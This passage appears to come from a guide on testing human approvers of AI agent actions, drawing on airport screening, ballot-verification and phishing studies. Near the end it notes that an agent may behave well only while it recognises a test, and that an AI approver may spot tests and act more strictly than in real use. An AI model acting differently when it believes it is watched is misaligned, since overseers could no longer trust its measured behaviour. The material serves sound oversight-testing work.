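Many airports run seeded tests all the time. Software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, EU rules require screeners who detect too few of the pictures to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the European airport in the study detected 88% of the pictures.

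Airports also use the pictures to keep screeners alert, by making threats more common and giving regular feedback. The 88% catch rate therefore applies to people who expect false threats every day. A company could test its approvers the same way, but the catch rate might not stay as high if it stopped the tests.

Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the pictures, and about 34% of the airport's images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images showing loose items in a tray but 8% of those showing a bag. Screeners who notice such flaws may be detecting the editing rather than the weapon, which would make the hit rate too high.

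Undercover tests in the United States had far worse results. Government testers got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts (Fortune, 2015). One tester set off the metal detector, but the officer who searched him failed to identify the fake explosive taped to his back. Two years later, the failure rate was still around 80%, according to a source cited by Fortune (2017). These figures aren't directly comparable with the 88%, because they come from another country, cover equipment and procedures as well as people, and involve testers who were trying to beat the system. But approvers also face people trying to beat the system, so a high score on routine test images is weak evidence that they would stop an attacker.

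GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US government's auditors, indicates that who runs the tests also matters. The auditors compared results from the same undercover tests run by airport staff and by headquarters staff, and concluded that the airport security agency couldn't ensure the quality of the airport-run results. They also found that inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses since 2015 to the agency's process for fixing them, and that the agency hadn't formally resolved any by September 2018.

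### Altered ballots in a mock election

Some American voters choose candidates on a touch screen, and the machine prints a paper ballot for a scanner to count. If an attacker changes what the machine prints, only the voter can notice. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested how often voters notice. In 2019 they set up mock polling places in two Michigan libraries and told 241 visitors that the study was about the usability of a new voting machine. The machine showed each person's choices correctly on screen but altered one of the 13 races on every printed ballot.

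| What voters received | Voters | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 91 | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 6.7% |
| A reminder at check-in | 30 | 6.7% |
| A reminder after printing that the paper is the official record | 25 | 16.0% |
| A question after printing: had they reviewed each selection? | 31 | 12.9% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the reminder after printing | 13 | 38.5% |
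| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question after printing | 21 | 85.7% |

Without a reminder, about 40% of voters looked at the printed ballot for at least two seconds, and most of them didn't report the error. The sign failed partly because 11 of the 30 people never noticed it. One voter, asked about reviewing the paper, replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right", but the scanner reads only the paper.

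The 85.7% comes from only 21 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 97%. The researchers also chose the candidates on the list, and people may check unfamiliar names more carefully than names they chose themselves. Even so, the results support showing the user's original instruction beside the action, as Hossain and colleagues' best screen did. They also suggest prompting the user to compare the two just before the final click.

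People can do much better when checking is their whole task. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022), participants who were required to look for changes made 4 errors across 1,440 contests. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020) points out that most earlier figures included voters who never looked. To distinguish approvers who don't look from those who look but can't tell, a designer can use the same bad requests twice, once hidden in ordinary work and once in a test they know about. Approvers who pass the test but miss the hidden requests aren't looking. If they fail both, the screen probably doesn't give them enough to judge by.

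Because Bernhard and colleagues altered every ballot, they couldn't measure how often people report errors that aren't there. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024), a study of a different voting system, included groups who used an honest machine and asked them the same question about irregularities.

### Simulated phishing

Phishing simulations are the closest common test of how staff respond to an imitation. An employer sends staff fake messages designed to get them to click a link, and those who click often get a short lesson. The largest trial described here, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), followed 19,789 employees of a California hospital system through eight monthly tests.

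Click rates varied widely with the wording of the message. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%. An employer that sent the first message in January and the second in June might wrongly conclude that its staff had become careless. To compare approvers over time, testers need to use the same mix of bad requests each time or randomly choose who gets which request.

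A single round also makes people look safer than they are. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds who avoided the first seven messages fell for the last one.

The researchers randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page. Employees assigned to a lesson failed only 1.7 percentage points less often, on average, than the control group. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were less likely to fail later tests, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

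In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) tested more than 14,000 employees over 15 months and found that such lessons didn't help and could even make people more likely to fall for phishing. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* reports a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months, but says its methods didn't fully rule out other explanations. The hospital trial is stronger evidence because it compared trained and untrained staff who received the same messages. Designers should therefore use seeded requests to measure approvers' performance, but shouldn't count on these tests to improve it.

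Lain and colleagues got more promising results from letting employees report suspicious emails. The company detected new phishing campaigns quickly, and employees kept reporting over long periods. An approval screen could offer "Refuse and report" as well as "Refuse", so that one alert approver could protect everyone else who receives the same request.

### What seeded tests miss

People who know they are being watched, as Anthropic's testers did, may be more careful than usual. News of a test can also spread through a workplace. Bernhard and colleagues found that people who voted at the same time as someone who noticed an error were not significantly more likely to notice their own, but this might be different for colleagues who share a chat channel.

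An attacker also chooses requests and victims deliberately. A dishonest voting machine could alter the ballots of people who leave races blank, since those voters seemed somewhat less likely to notice errors. In the browser game, an attacker could hide theft behind a familiar script name, a trick players missed 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of that type. A tester should report the lowest catch rate as well as the average, because an attacker who learns which requests get through will keep using them.

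An agent that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Seeding test requests at the gateway avoids this problem, because the agent never handles them. If the approver is an AI model, it may also recognise a test, for example from an invented company name or a server that doesn't exist, and judge the request more strictly than it would in real use. To address this, a tester can reuse real incidents with only the names changed, then ask the model separately which requests look like tests. If it guesses better than chance, its catch rate may not hold in real use. Failing to pick out the tests wouldn't prove that the rate holds, since a model might not reveal everything it has noticed. Anthropic warns that its reviewer's 7% miss rate against Apollo's artificial attacks isn't an estimate for real traffic.

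### Testing staff fairly

A seeded test deceives employees, and a badly run one can damage their trust in their employer. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that phishing training can leave employees with misunderstandings and too much confidence, and cites earlier work on how it can cause conflict with staff. Ho and colleagues review other research that links the tests to stress and to fatigue from too many warnings, although employees who volunteered for interviews often liked the tests.

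The hospital's employees knew that it ran phishing simulations but not when. It assured them that their results wouldn't affect their jobs, and the outside researchers received only anonymous data. The same terms would suit an approval test. The designer should also tell people soon after a seeded request that it was a test, so that nobody wastes time investigating it as a real attack. The tests should not run during emergencies, when a false alarm could delay urgent work.
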